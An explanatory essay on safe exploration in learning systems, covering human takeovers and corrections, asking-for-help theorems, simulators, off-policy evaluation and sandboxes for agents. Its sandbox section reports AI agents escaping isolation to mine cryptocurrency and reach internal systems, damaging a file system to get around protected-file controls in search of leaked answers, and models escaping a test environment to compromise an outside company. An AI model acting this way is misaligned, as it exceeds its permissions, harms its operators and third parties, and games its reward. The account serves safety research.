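human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person had to watch the agent for a little over four hours to train the blocker (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophic attempt × 120 examples). The time was this short because a new agent often tries catastrophic actions. If the agent had already learned to avoid most of them and attempted one in about 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale.

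Those estimates date from 2017, when agents learned from random play over millions of frames. Robots now usually start from human demonstrations and practise for hours, so one person can watch all their practice.

### Takeovers as a reward signal

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained a small electric car using a safety driver's takeovers as the only measure of good driving. They rewarded the car for the distance it travelled before the driver took control. The car started with a randomly initialised policy on 250 metres of private road. Each attempt ended when the driver intervened or the speed passed 10 kilometres an hour.

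A version that first compressed the camera image learned to drive the whole road after 11 attempts and 15 minutes. A version that used the raw image took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and still needed one takeover in the test. Driving straight ahead required 11 takeovers. The test used the same road as the training, so the result is little evidence about driving elsewhere, but it shows that a car can begin with almost no skill if it moves slowly and someone is ready to take the wheel. The researchers also had to consider the driver when designing the exploration. Random steering that changed less and soon returned to normal was easier for the driver to anticipate, but it gave the car less varied experience.

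Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that as the car improves, the driver intervenes less, so the reward gives the car less information.

Expert Intervention Learning learns more from the same supervision by also using the time when the supervisor does nothing. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on simulated and real driving. The learner treats its behaviour as good enough whenever the expert leaves it alone. When the expert takes over, the learner treats the situation as bad and the expert's driving as a nearly ideal way to recover. It learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. However, the algorithm can't distinguish approval from inattention, so if the expert looks at a phone for ten seconds, it records the driving during that time as acceptable.

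### Robots that learn from corrections

Robot researchers often bring in a supervisor because the robot would otherwise learn nothing. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on twelve tasks with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times. For most tasks, the operator then watched the robot practise and took over with a hand controller when it got stuck or headed for a state it could not recover from. The robot learned from these corrections by reinforcement learning, so it could become better at the task than the operator.

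Eleven of the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Afterwards, the robots succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on every task, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per task. Imitation learning averaged about 50% success, mostly with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of correction.

The researchers repeated three of the tasks with less help. With no demonstrations or corrections, the robots never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no live corrections, they succeeded 48% of the time at inserting a memory card, 0% at fitting a car dashboard and 100% at flipping an object in a pan. The robots therefore needed live correction for some tasks but not others.

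As well as the operator's supervision, tasks involving contact had a separate controller that limited how the arm could move, so that random actions would be safe to try. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long takeovers that finish the task, because the robot then overestimates how well its own actions were working.

The company Physical Intelligence used corrections to further train a larger model, which it had already trained on many tasks and kinds of robot. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, called RECAP. Robots attempt a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control. A second model learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing, and the researchers use its predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. They train the robot on both kinds of action,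 then prompt it to take the better kind.

Training on cardboard box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. The final robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts, and its hourly output doubled. In another test, robots learned without corrections to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and get past difficulties in exploration.

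Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce the operator's work. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* needed no new corrections after their initial training and reached 93.3% to 99.2% success on five tasks. *BEE* trains a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections are. *BEE* averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods, and had the lowest intervention rate on every real-world task.

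In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) automated most of the interventions. Their system learns which of three controllers to use in each situation: the learning policy, a routine that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, or a scripted plan for the task. It occasionally withholds help to test what the policy can do alone. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

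| System | Practice on real machines | Human help during practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, better version | 15 minutes | Driver ended each failed attempt | Whole road without a takeover |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 6 hours per task | Corrections on most tasks, falling over time | 100% on twelve tasks |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 attempts | Interventions in 720 attempts | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
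| Lin and colleagues | 29 to 131 minutes per task | Person in control for 0.77% of steps | 89.67% on average over five tasks |

When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their own five tasks, a person controlled the arm for 54.03% of the steps and the average success rate was 83.67%. The fall from 54.03% to 0.77% greatly reduces manual work, but it does not reduce the attention required by as much. In a 131-minute session, 0.77% is about one minute, but someone had to watch for the other 130 minutes because the person remained the safety override. Most of the takeovers came early, when the policy could enter unsafe states without warning.

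None of these robots was learning to handle people. When a robot drops a ring, the operator can put it back, but the theory of irreversible harm is about mistakes that nobody can correct this way.

### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an agent has two buttons that it cannot tell apart. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learning rule can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out which button is which only by pressing one, and it cannot undo that choice.

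Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a stronger result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it then stands. They considered agents that achieve this in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently rule anything out. However often an action has gone badly, in some possible environment it will lead to a great reward next time, so the agent has to keep testing it. If one of the things it could test is fatal, it will eventually test that too. The theorem states that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided, roughly, that it cannot come arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward. (An agent that was already close would have no reason to keep looking.)

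The theorem applies only to learning agents with a very strong guarantee, which a robot gives up when it stops exploring. It shows that this guarantee is the wrong thing to want in a dangerous world. The guarantee is also an odd standard of success because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, every action in Hell is equally bad, so an agent there counts as optimal from then on.

Even a small risk accumulates quickly. If an agent has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps is

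0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A home robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day would reach that point in ten days. To have a 99% chance of going a year without a catastrophe, its risk per decision could be no more than about one in 36 million. Nobody could establish such a figure by trial and error, since each failure in the experiment would be a catastrophe.

### Asking a mentor

The model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* takes this multiplication as its starting point. In each round, the agent observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs,

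μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this total gap to approach zero as T grows, and they also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, because someone who crosses a road safely does not learn whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. The model assumes local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

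|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Suppose L = 0.001 and the mentor has shown the robot how to lift the man from his armchair when he is wearing slippers. If the distance between that situation and one where he is wearing socks is 0.1, copying the lift adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. One such lift may be acceptable, but 10,000 could bring the chance of avoiding catastrophe down to 37% again. SafeOpt relies on a similar smoothness constant, but its user has to supply the value. Here the constant has to exist, but the agent doesn't need to know its value.

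#### When asking occasionally is not enough

Local generalization is too weak on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

A simple example shows how this can happen. All possible situations lie along a line of length 1, divided into 30,000 equal stretches. In each stretch, a coin flip determines which of two actions is right. The right action is perfectly safe, and the wrong one carries a risk of catastrophe equal to the distance to the nearest end of the stretch, which satisfies local generalization with L = 1. This risk averages 1 in 120,000. The agent makes a million decisions spread evenly along the line and can ask 1,000 questions. It can learn the right action in at most 1,000 stretches and has to guess in the other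 29,000 or more. About half of its guesses are wrong, which leaves it with less than a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Few human supervisors behave as arbitrarily as 30,000 coin flips, so the positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. For example, a home robot's mentor might approve a fast lift whenever the man's steadiness is above some threshold, and the robot knows that the threshold exists but not its value. An adversary can still defeat a learner on this class by choosing each situation to fall just where the learner is unsure. The theorem holds if the situations contain enough randomness, which makes the threshold class learnable, or if the class is one that a learner can master even against an adversary.

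#### How the algorithm works

The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method that would be good enough if catastrophe were impossible. It asks the mentor when the situation is too different from anything the mentor has already handled.

Neither part would be enough by itself. The ordinary method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be. If the agent makes M mistakes, each within a distance r of a situation in which the mentor took the same action, the added risk is at most

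M × L × r.

With 200 mistakes, L = 0.1 and r = 0.0005, that is 1%. A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous, but more situations then count as unfamiliar, so the agent has to ask more often. Plaut and colleagues prove that for a suitable choice of r, total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

An agent may never stop asking questions, even if the rate at which it asks them approaches zero. The rate also takes a long time to fall, and a family that buys a robot cares more about its first month.

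### When an action changes everything afterwards

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. This is too generous to the agent if its actions have lasting effects. Suppose a robot leaves a gate open at the top of the stairs and a toddler wanders through. The model would then compare the robot with a mentor facing the same terrible situation, even though the mentor would have closed the gate.

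In 2025, Plaut and colleagues removed this weakness. The agent and the mentor start in the same state but follow their own paths, and nobody resets the agent. The agent also has to earn reward, so it can't succeed by avoiding danger and doing nothing useful. They proved that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, under the same kinds of assumptions. Their theorem allows infinitely many states, while earlier guarantees of this type required a finite number, which would let an agent eventually ask about every one.

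It is a striking result, but as a safety guarantee for people it has two limits.

Harm matters here only if it lowers the agent's reward. Regret is now the total shortfall in reward, and the theorem requires the average shortfall per step to approach zero. A catastrophe that ruins the agent's prospects lowers its reward on every later step, so an agent that remains likely to cause one can't meet this standard. But a single scald still has almost no effect on the average, as in the first section, unless the designers make the injury reduce the reward permanently.

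The guaranteed bound on average regret also falls very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, halving the bound on average regret then takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about four million times for n = 10. The factor is far larger for a camera image, which contains many more than ten numbers.

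### Other agents that ask for help

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) addresses the same problem with a list of possible worlds. The agent assigns each world a probability, updates the probabilities as it learns, and hands the decision to the mentor when it cannot be confident that its own choice is safe. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. As long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's reward approaches the best possible. The result requires a finite number of states and possible worlds, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

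Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, from 2020, keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each policy by the model in which that policy does worst. On its own it would explore very little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. But the performance guarantee is measured from the agent's current situation, so it does not count earlier damage. The design is idealised and would need far more computing power than any real robot has.

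| Agent | What it assumes about the world | What it requires of the mentor | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | Finitely many states and possible worlds | Always safe, sometimes takes the best action | Reward approaches the best possible |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | The truth is among the models considered | May be imperfect | Probably no unprecedented events, and future reward at least close to the mentor's |
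| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Similar situations call for similar actions | May be imperfect, but learnable | Total risk approaches the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, with lasting effects and no resets | May be imperfect, but learnable | Average reward approaches the mentor's |

The designs differ most in how the agent decides when to ask. The two older agents compare explicit models of the world, which is very general but soon becomes impossible to compute. The newer ones only measure distances between situations, which takes much less computation but depends on measuring the right things. If a robot's description of a kitchen leaves out whether the kettle has just boiled, two situations that call for different actions can have zero distance between them. No value of L is then large enough, and the robot will act confidently when it should ask.

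### Is the mentor good enough?

All of the theorems that allow for an imperfect mentor guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. A human supervisor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% per decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, and so does an agent with zero regret. The theorems limit the risk that the agent adds, but someone still has to show that the supervisor's own risk is acceptable.

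Kosoy's stronger guarantee requires a mentor who never takes an unsafe action, and evidence from robot learning suggests that people do not meet this condition. RECAP labels every human correction as a good action. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also say that even experts can't maintain consistent quality and that a takeover is itself disruptive. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with dexterous hands, treats corrections as data of mixed quality because the person's movements and the robot's do not line up at the moment of handover. This mismatch would be dangerous while a robot was lifting someone out of a chair, though harmless if it was only holding a towel.

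The mentor must also be available. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists several systems that share operators among many robots or call for one only when necessary. Suppose each of 100 robots needs a person 0.77% of the time, the rate Lin and colleagues achieved, and the needs arise independently. On average, fewer than one robot needs help at any moment, but about 18% of the time two or more do, and a single operator would have to leave at least one waiting. With two operators, a robot would have to wait about 4% of the time. Real robots' needs are unlikely to be independent, since a power cut or a faulty software update would affect many of them together.

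The theoretical models assume that the human answers immediately. A robot can wait for an answer when it asks which cupboard the pans go in, but not when it is in the middle of a lift.

### Will anyone notice in time?

An agent that asks for help alerts its supervisor that a decision is needed. Otherwise, intervention depends on the supervisor's attention, and the supervisor has less and less to do as the robot improves. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A safety driver was at the wheel during the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018.

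Supervision is still worth having, as a simple calculation shows. The robot in the first section took about one dangerous action a day and had a 97% chance of injuring someone within a year. A supervisor who stopped 95% of those actions would reduce that chance to about 17%, but would have to watch 1,000 decisions for each dangerous one. If their attention slipped and they stopped only half, the chance would be 84%.

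If the agent decides when to ask for help, a person doesn't have to watch it continuously. But Spencer and colleagues argue that people find it harder to give intermittent answers in real time than to control a machine without interruption, and that their delays can make the machine unstable. They prefer to let the person decide when to take over, which they say reduces the burden of staying alert but does not remove it. Their objection applies mainly to steering and similar continuous control, and is weaker when a robot pauses before a task to ask whether it should start.

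Some events happen too fast for any human supervisor to intervene. In *Trial without Error*, the human overseers needed an average of 0.8 seconds per observation, even with the game slowed down for them. That figure gives a sense of scale, though it does not measure emergency reactions. In 0.8 seconds, a car at Wayve's limit of 10 kilometres an hour travels 2.2 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 80 centimetres, more than enough to reach someone standing next to it. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot to knock a block out of a tower with a whip, they did not use live corrections because these would have been impractical. Automatic braking, which can respond within milliseconds, is better suited to these cases.

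Other dangers develop slowly enough for a supervisor to react but are hard to see coming. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment, such as a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier and the point can't be saved by the time anyone sees the problem. Similarly, a man may fall while a robot is lifting him because it placed his feet badly several seconds before. Once he starts to tip, a supervisor who takes over may only be able to choose how he lands.

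## Moving trial and error into simulators and sandboxes

Designers don't need to depend on a supervisor's reactions if they can move dangerous trials to a place where nobody gets hurt. In a simulator, a robot can repeatedly drop a virtual person. It can also learn from records of what people and machines have already done, and an agent that works on computers can practise on an isolated, disposable machine. Simulators and records help only to the extent that they resemble the world the agent will work in, and an isolated machine helps only while it stays isolated.

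### A humanoid that learned to walk in simulation

Walking is a good skill to train in simulation because a humanoid robot falls often while learning and can hurt people nearby when it does. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a walking controller for its Figure 02 robot.

1. Engineers ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel, which gave them years of practice in a few hours.
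2. They gave each simulated robot slightly different physical properties and exposed it to varied ground, changes in its motors, trips, slips and shoves.
3. One neural network learned to control all of them. It earned reward for imitating human walking, keeping to the requested speed, saving power and coping with pushes and rough ground.
4. The engineers copied the finished network onto real robots with no further training. A separate controller on each robot corrected the forces in its joints about a thousand times a second.

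Varying the simulator's properties in this way is called domain randomisation. A network trained on both slippery and rough floors can't rely on any particular amount of friction, so it may handle the real robot like one more simulated variant. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustment. It published no fall rates and no tests near people, so the demonstration is evidence that the method transfers to hardware but provides little evidence about safety. The company also acknowledges that a simulator-trained policy is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

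### The sim-to-real gap

Differences between a simulator and the world, known as the sim-to-real gap, can make a policy that was safe in simulation unsafe in use. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists dozens of causes. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as rigid, although real ones bend under load. Simulated motors respond at once, but real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery drains. Contact is especially hard to calculate because materials deform and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Safety measures can also widen the gap. Engineers often program invisible walls into a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy first encounters them in use.

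Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more dangerous because it searches for whatever earns reward. If the simulator gives a robot's feet too much grip on wet floors, the robot may learn to hurry across them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits such errors can endanger people nearby when it is transferred to a real robot.

They separate the mismatch between the two environments from its effect on a particular policy π, which they call the performance gap:

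performance gap = |expected reward of π in simulation − expected reward of π in reality|.

This gap can be small even when the simulator gets many details wrong, so designers don't have to copy the world exactly. For safety, the corresponding gap is between simulated and real harm. Understating harm is the worse error because the robot can then injure someone, whereas exaggerating it keeps the robot from doing some of what it could do safely.

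Engineers can narrow the gap between the simulator and the real robot by measuring the robot's mass, friction and delays and correcting the simulator to match. They can also run the robot slowly at first, because errors matter less at low speed. With domain randomisation, they instead assume the simulator will be wrong and train the policy to handle a range of errors.

But ordinary domain randomisation averages results across simulations. Suppose a robot practises on ten simulated floors under a budget of 25 units of harm. On nine floors its policy causes 5 units, and on the most slippery it causes 100. The average is 14.5, so the policy passes. If the floor in the man's home resembles the slippery one, the robot will cause four times the permitted harm.

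### SPiDR

One remedy is to make the agent avoid actions whose results depend heavily on which simulator is right. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty to the safety cost during training:

training cost = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a).

Here c is the ordinary safety cost, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, as in SOOPER. To calculate v, the algorithm runs the same action in several simulators with different physical properties and measures the variance of their predictions about what happens next.

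Suppose four simulators predict that a robot turning slowly will slide 1, 1, 2 and 2 centimetres, a variance of 0.25. For a fast turn they predict 1, 4, 9 and 14 centimetres, a variance of 24.5. With λ = 0.1, the slow turn adds 0.025 to the cost and the fast turn adds 2.45. An agent with a limited budget will mostly turn slowly, even if none of the simulators shows it hitting anything.

Under the safety theorem, the real expected harm stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the extra harm the simulators' errors could cause. Nobody can calculate that extra harm from simulation alone, but As and colleagues show that the simulators' disagreement can be used in its place when the real world is close to the simulated range and λ is large enough. In practice, they start with a large λ on the real machine and reduce it until the measured harm approaches the budget. With a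 high enough starting value, the first real run was already safe, but the tuning consists of live trials.

They tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 robot dog, training every policy only in simulation. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both machines, whereas ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both. SPiDR sacrificed little reward to do so. On the car, it even earned more than domain randomisation, whose policy was often too fast and overshot its target. On the dog, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved to the real machine. With SPiDR, the dog completed all its trials without falling, whereas with a rival method, RAMU, it succeeded in 12% and fell in the rest. RAMU had trained on only one version of the simulator, so part of that difference probably comes from randomisation and not from the penalty.

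Adding more variety to the simulation would not have kept the car within the limit. In a simulated version of the task, the researchers widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation still broke the limit.

The researchers also trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another that included effects missing from the first, such as the forces on the car's tyres. SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks. This is encouraging because disagreement among simulators could miss an effect that none of them contains. Eight simulators were enough to keep the tested tasks safe, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer.

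The real-world evidence is still narrow, with five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the dog. The dog's safety cost counted the moments when a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Limiting that cost protects the dog's legs, but not a person standing nearby.

### Learning from recorded data

A robot can also learn from recordings of what others have done, without trying anything itself during training. This method is called offline reinforcement learning. A company might record care workers helping people out of chairs and train a policy on the recordings. Wendl and colleagues used this method to build one of SOOPER's backup policies from recorded driving, and built another in a simulator.

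The weakness is that the agent must estimate the value of actions that rarely or never appear in the records. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose the overestimated ones. A robot learning live would soon discover the mistake, possibly by harming someone, but further training on the same recordings will not reveal it. Designers therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or penalise unfamiliar actions. This makes the robot safer but limits how much it can improve on the people it learned from.

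#### Judging a new policy from old logs

Before using a new policy, designers would like to know how much harm it will cause. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs that a different policy produced. The standard tool is importance weighting. For n separate decisions, the estimate is

estimated harm = (1/n) × Σ [π(a_i | x_i) / b(a_i | x_i)] × c_i,

where x_i is the situation in record i, a_i the action taken and c_i the harm that followed. The new policy would choose that action with probability π(a_i | x_i), and the old policy chose it with probability b(a_i | x_i). If the new policy would choose an action twice as often as the old one did, each record of that action counts double.

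Suppose the old policy lifted the man with a familiar hold 99% of the time and a new hold 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 recorded lifts, ten used the new hold. Designers want to know how often a policy that always uses the new hold would bruise him. The 990 familiar lifts get a weight of 0/0.99 = 0, and the ten others get a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If the true rate is one bruise in 20 lifts, or 5%, the designers could see any of these results:

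| Bruises in the ten lifts | Estimated bruise rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 31.5% |
| 2 or more | 20% or more | 8.6% |

The estimates would average 5% over many such logs, but no single log can produce an estimate of 5%, and the most likely estimate makes the hold look harmless. The typical error is about 7 percentage points. It would be about 1 point if the old policy had used each hold half the time, because there would then be about 500 relevant lifts.

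Severe harm is even harder to judge. After ten lifts without a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the old policy never used the new hold, the log contains no evidence about it, and the formula requires dividing by zero.

The problem is worse for chains of decisions because a record's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose each record contains 20 decisions, and the old policy chose randomly between two actions at each one. A new policy that makes a fixed choice at each step would match about one record in a million, and that record would get a weight of about a million.

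Statisticians often cap the weights to prevent one record from dominating the result. With a cap of 10 in the lifting example, the estimate would average 0.5% instead of 5%. Underestimating reward leads to caution, but underestimating harm makes a dangerous policy look safer than it is, in this case ten times safer. Another approach, doubly robust estimation, uses a model to predict the harm and applies the weights only to the model's errors. This reduces the noise if the model is good, but ten lifts provide little evidence for training or correcting it.

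The formula also assumes that the designers know what the old policy based its choices on. A care worker might have tried the new hold only on days when the man seemed steady. If the records leave out how steady he seemed, the hold will look safer than it is, and collecting more records of the same kind won't fix the error.

Logs can also help check a simulator. Engineers replay the recorded actions in the simulator and measure how far the simulated robot drifts from the real one's path. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when a live test would be too dangerous or expensive. But the check covers only actions that someone has already taken. Cautious operators take few dangerous actions, so the logs contain the least data on the actions designers most need to check.

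### Sandboxes for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a model like those behind chatbots to act on a computer, such as by editing files and running programs. A careless trial on a customer's machine could delete the customer's work, so companies train these agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers or parts of computers that behave like separate ones.

Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, which starts with the files and tools for one task. The agent runs commands and sees the results, and another program scores the work, often by running tests. The platform then discards the sandbox, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

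A sandbox runs real programs, so it has no equivalent of a simulator's inaccurate friction, but its tasks and surroundings can differ from those in real use. The coding company Cursor tries to reduce that difference by imitating its customers' sessions as closely as possible and giving the agent the same tools it will have when deployed, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), though it also trains on live users.

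*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for training and evaluation. One installation of about 160 machines runs around three million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once. That is far more than people could watch, so most of the protection has to come from the sandboxes' isolation.

#### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

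That isolation failed at Alibaba while a team was training an agent called ROME. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system that gave each task its own sandbox with restricted network access. The company's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and what looked like cryptocurrency mining.

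The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

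*Let It Flow* reports that the first warning came from the firewall, not from training metrics. A company that watched only the agent's scores could have missed the problem. The team later built training examples in which the agent had to recognise such hazards and choose a safe course. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had also tightened the agent's restrictions.

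The incident is good evidence that an agent can cause harm outside its sandbox while it is still learning, but weaker evidence about exploration. Random variation in the agent's choices may have produced the behaviour first, but the reward could have encouraged it, or the model could have picked it up from earlier training data. The team calls the events side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but in its account of the incident it does not distinguish between these explanations or say how many episodes there were. The known harm was to the company, which lost computing power and was exposed to legal risk.

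#### Agents that crashed their own machines

DeepSeek's account, from September 2026, contains clearer examples of actions with unforeseen results. One agent ran an ordinary search through all the files on its machine, and the search reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the core of the operating system. Another, working on a security exercise, attacked its own machine instead of the separate target it was meant to use, with the same result. A third ran a command that printed text endlessly, and the recorded output filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to ordinary commands and mistakes, not to attempts to do damage.

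The machines that crashed ran sandboxes. DeepSeek keeps these machines on a separate network from the servers that train the model, with one controlled route between the two. This limits the damage, but a crash can still affect other agents, because one host can hold up to 3,200 of the lighter sandboxes, which all share its operating system kernel. Virtual machines isolate each agent better, but they use more memory and take longer to start.

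Some of DeepSeek's agents instead caused trouble because they were looking for leaked answers to their tasks, and one damaged a file system while trying to get around the controls on protected files. This is a problem with the reward, since copying an answer can score as well as working it out. In response, DeepSeek restricted which files, internal channels and network services the agents could reach. Huang and colleagues say these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering bugs in the operating system.

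Isolation can also fail when no learning is taking place. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### What simulated people leave out

Simulated people are much cruder than simulated floors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually give them preset movements and a few basic reactions to the robot, because real behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. A robot that has practised on men who sit still will have no experience of one who panics and grabs its arm. SPiDR's penalty wouldn't help either, because if the man sits still in every simulator, they will all predict that the lift is safe. Designers could randomise his reactions, but they would first need to know what range to cover, and they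 can't measure fear the way they measure friction.

Researchers have measured the gap more carefully for conversation. Companies often have one language model play the customer while they train or test another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulated customers with 451 real people. Each group took the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did.

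This may be because the simulated customers in the transcripts tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small test, prompting one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6.

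An automatic score can also be a poor measure of what people want. A conversation passed the test only if the company's database ended up in exactly the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and judged 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. An agent trained on that score would often learn to avoid conversations that had satisfied the customer.

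These figures probably understate the difference in some respects, because the participants acted out a customer's problem with no money or holiday at stake. The study also used only one agent and mostly English-speaking Americans. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If designers rely on simulation, these speakers are more likely to encounter an agent's undiscovered mistakes.

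Real requests also tend to be vaguer than the ones researchers write. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the typical request was 390 characters long in tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 characters in public coding tests.

For these reasons, simulation can reduce the number of live trials and make the first ones less dangerous, but it can't replace them. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a procedure for robots that includes testing the policy in the real world, adjusting the simulator and training again. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. People also change in response to the agent. After a month of smooth lifts, the man in the armchair may start leaning on the robot before it is ready, and recordings made before the robot arrived would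 not show this.

Even a robot that has stopped learning needs evidence from real use. If a company wants to be 95% confident that a lift learned in simulation causes an injury less than once in 2,000 lifts, it needs about 6,000 lifts of real people without an injury. That would take more than eight years with one robot making two lifts a day in a home, or a month with 100 robots in different homes. The people in those homes would be taking part in a safety trial, and if the company changed the policy during the trial, it could no longer simply add the earlier lifts to the count.

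## Learning from patients and software users

Health researchers already run trials in which an algorithm changes its behaviour while people use it. They need an ethics board's approval first, and they set limits in advance on what the algorithm may do. Software companies run similar experiments on far more people, and usually approve them internally.

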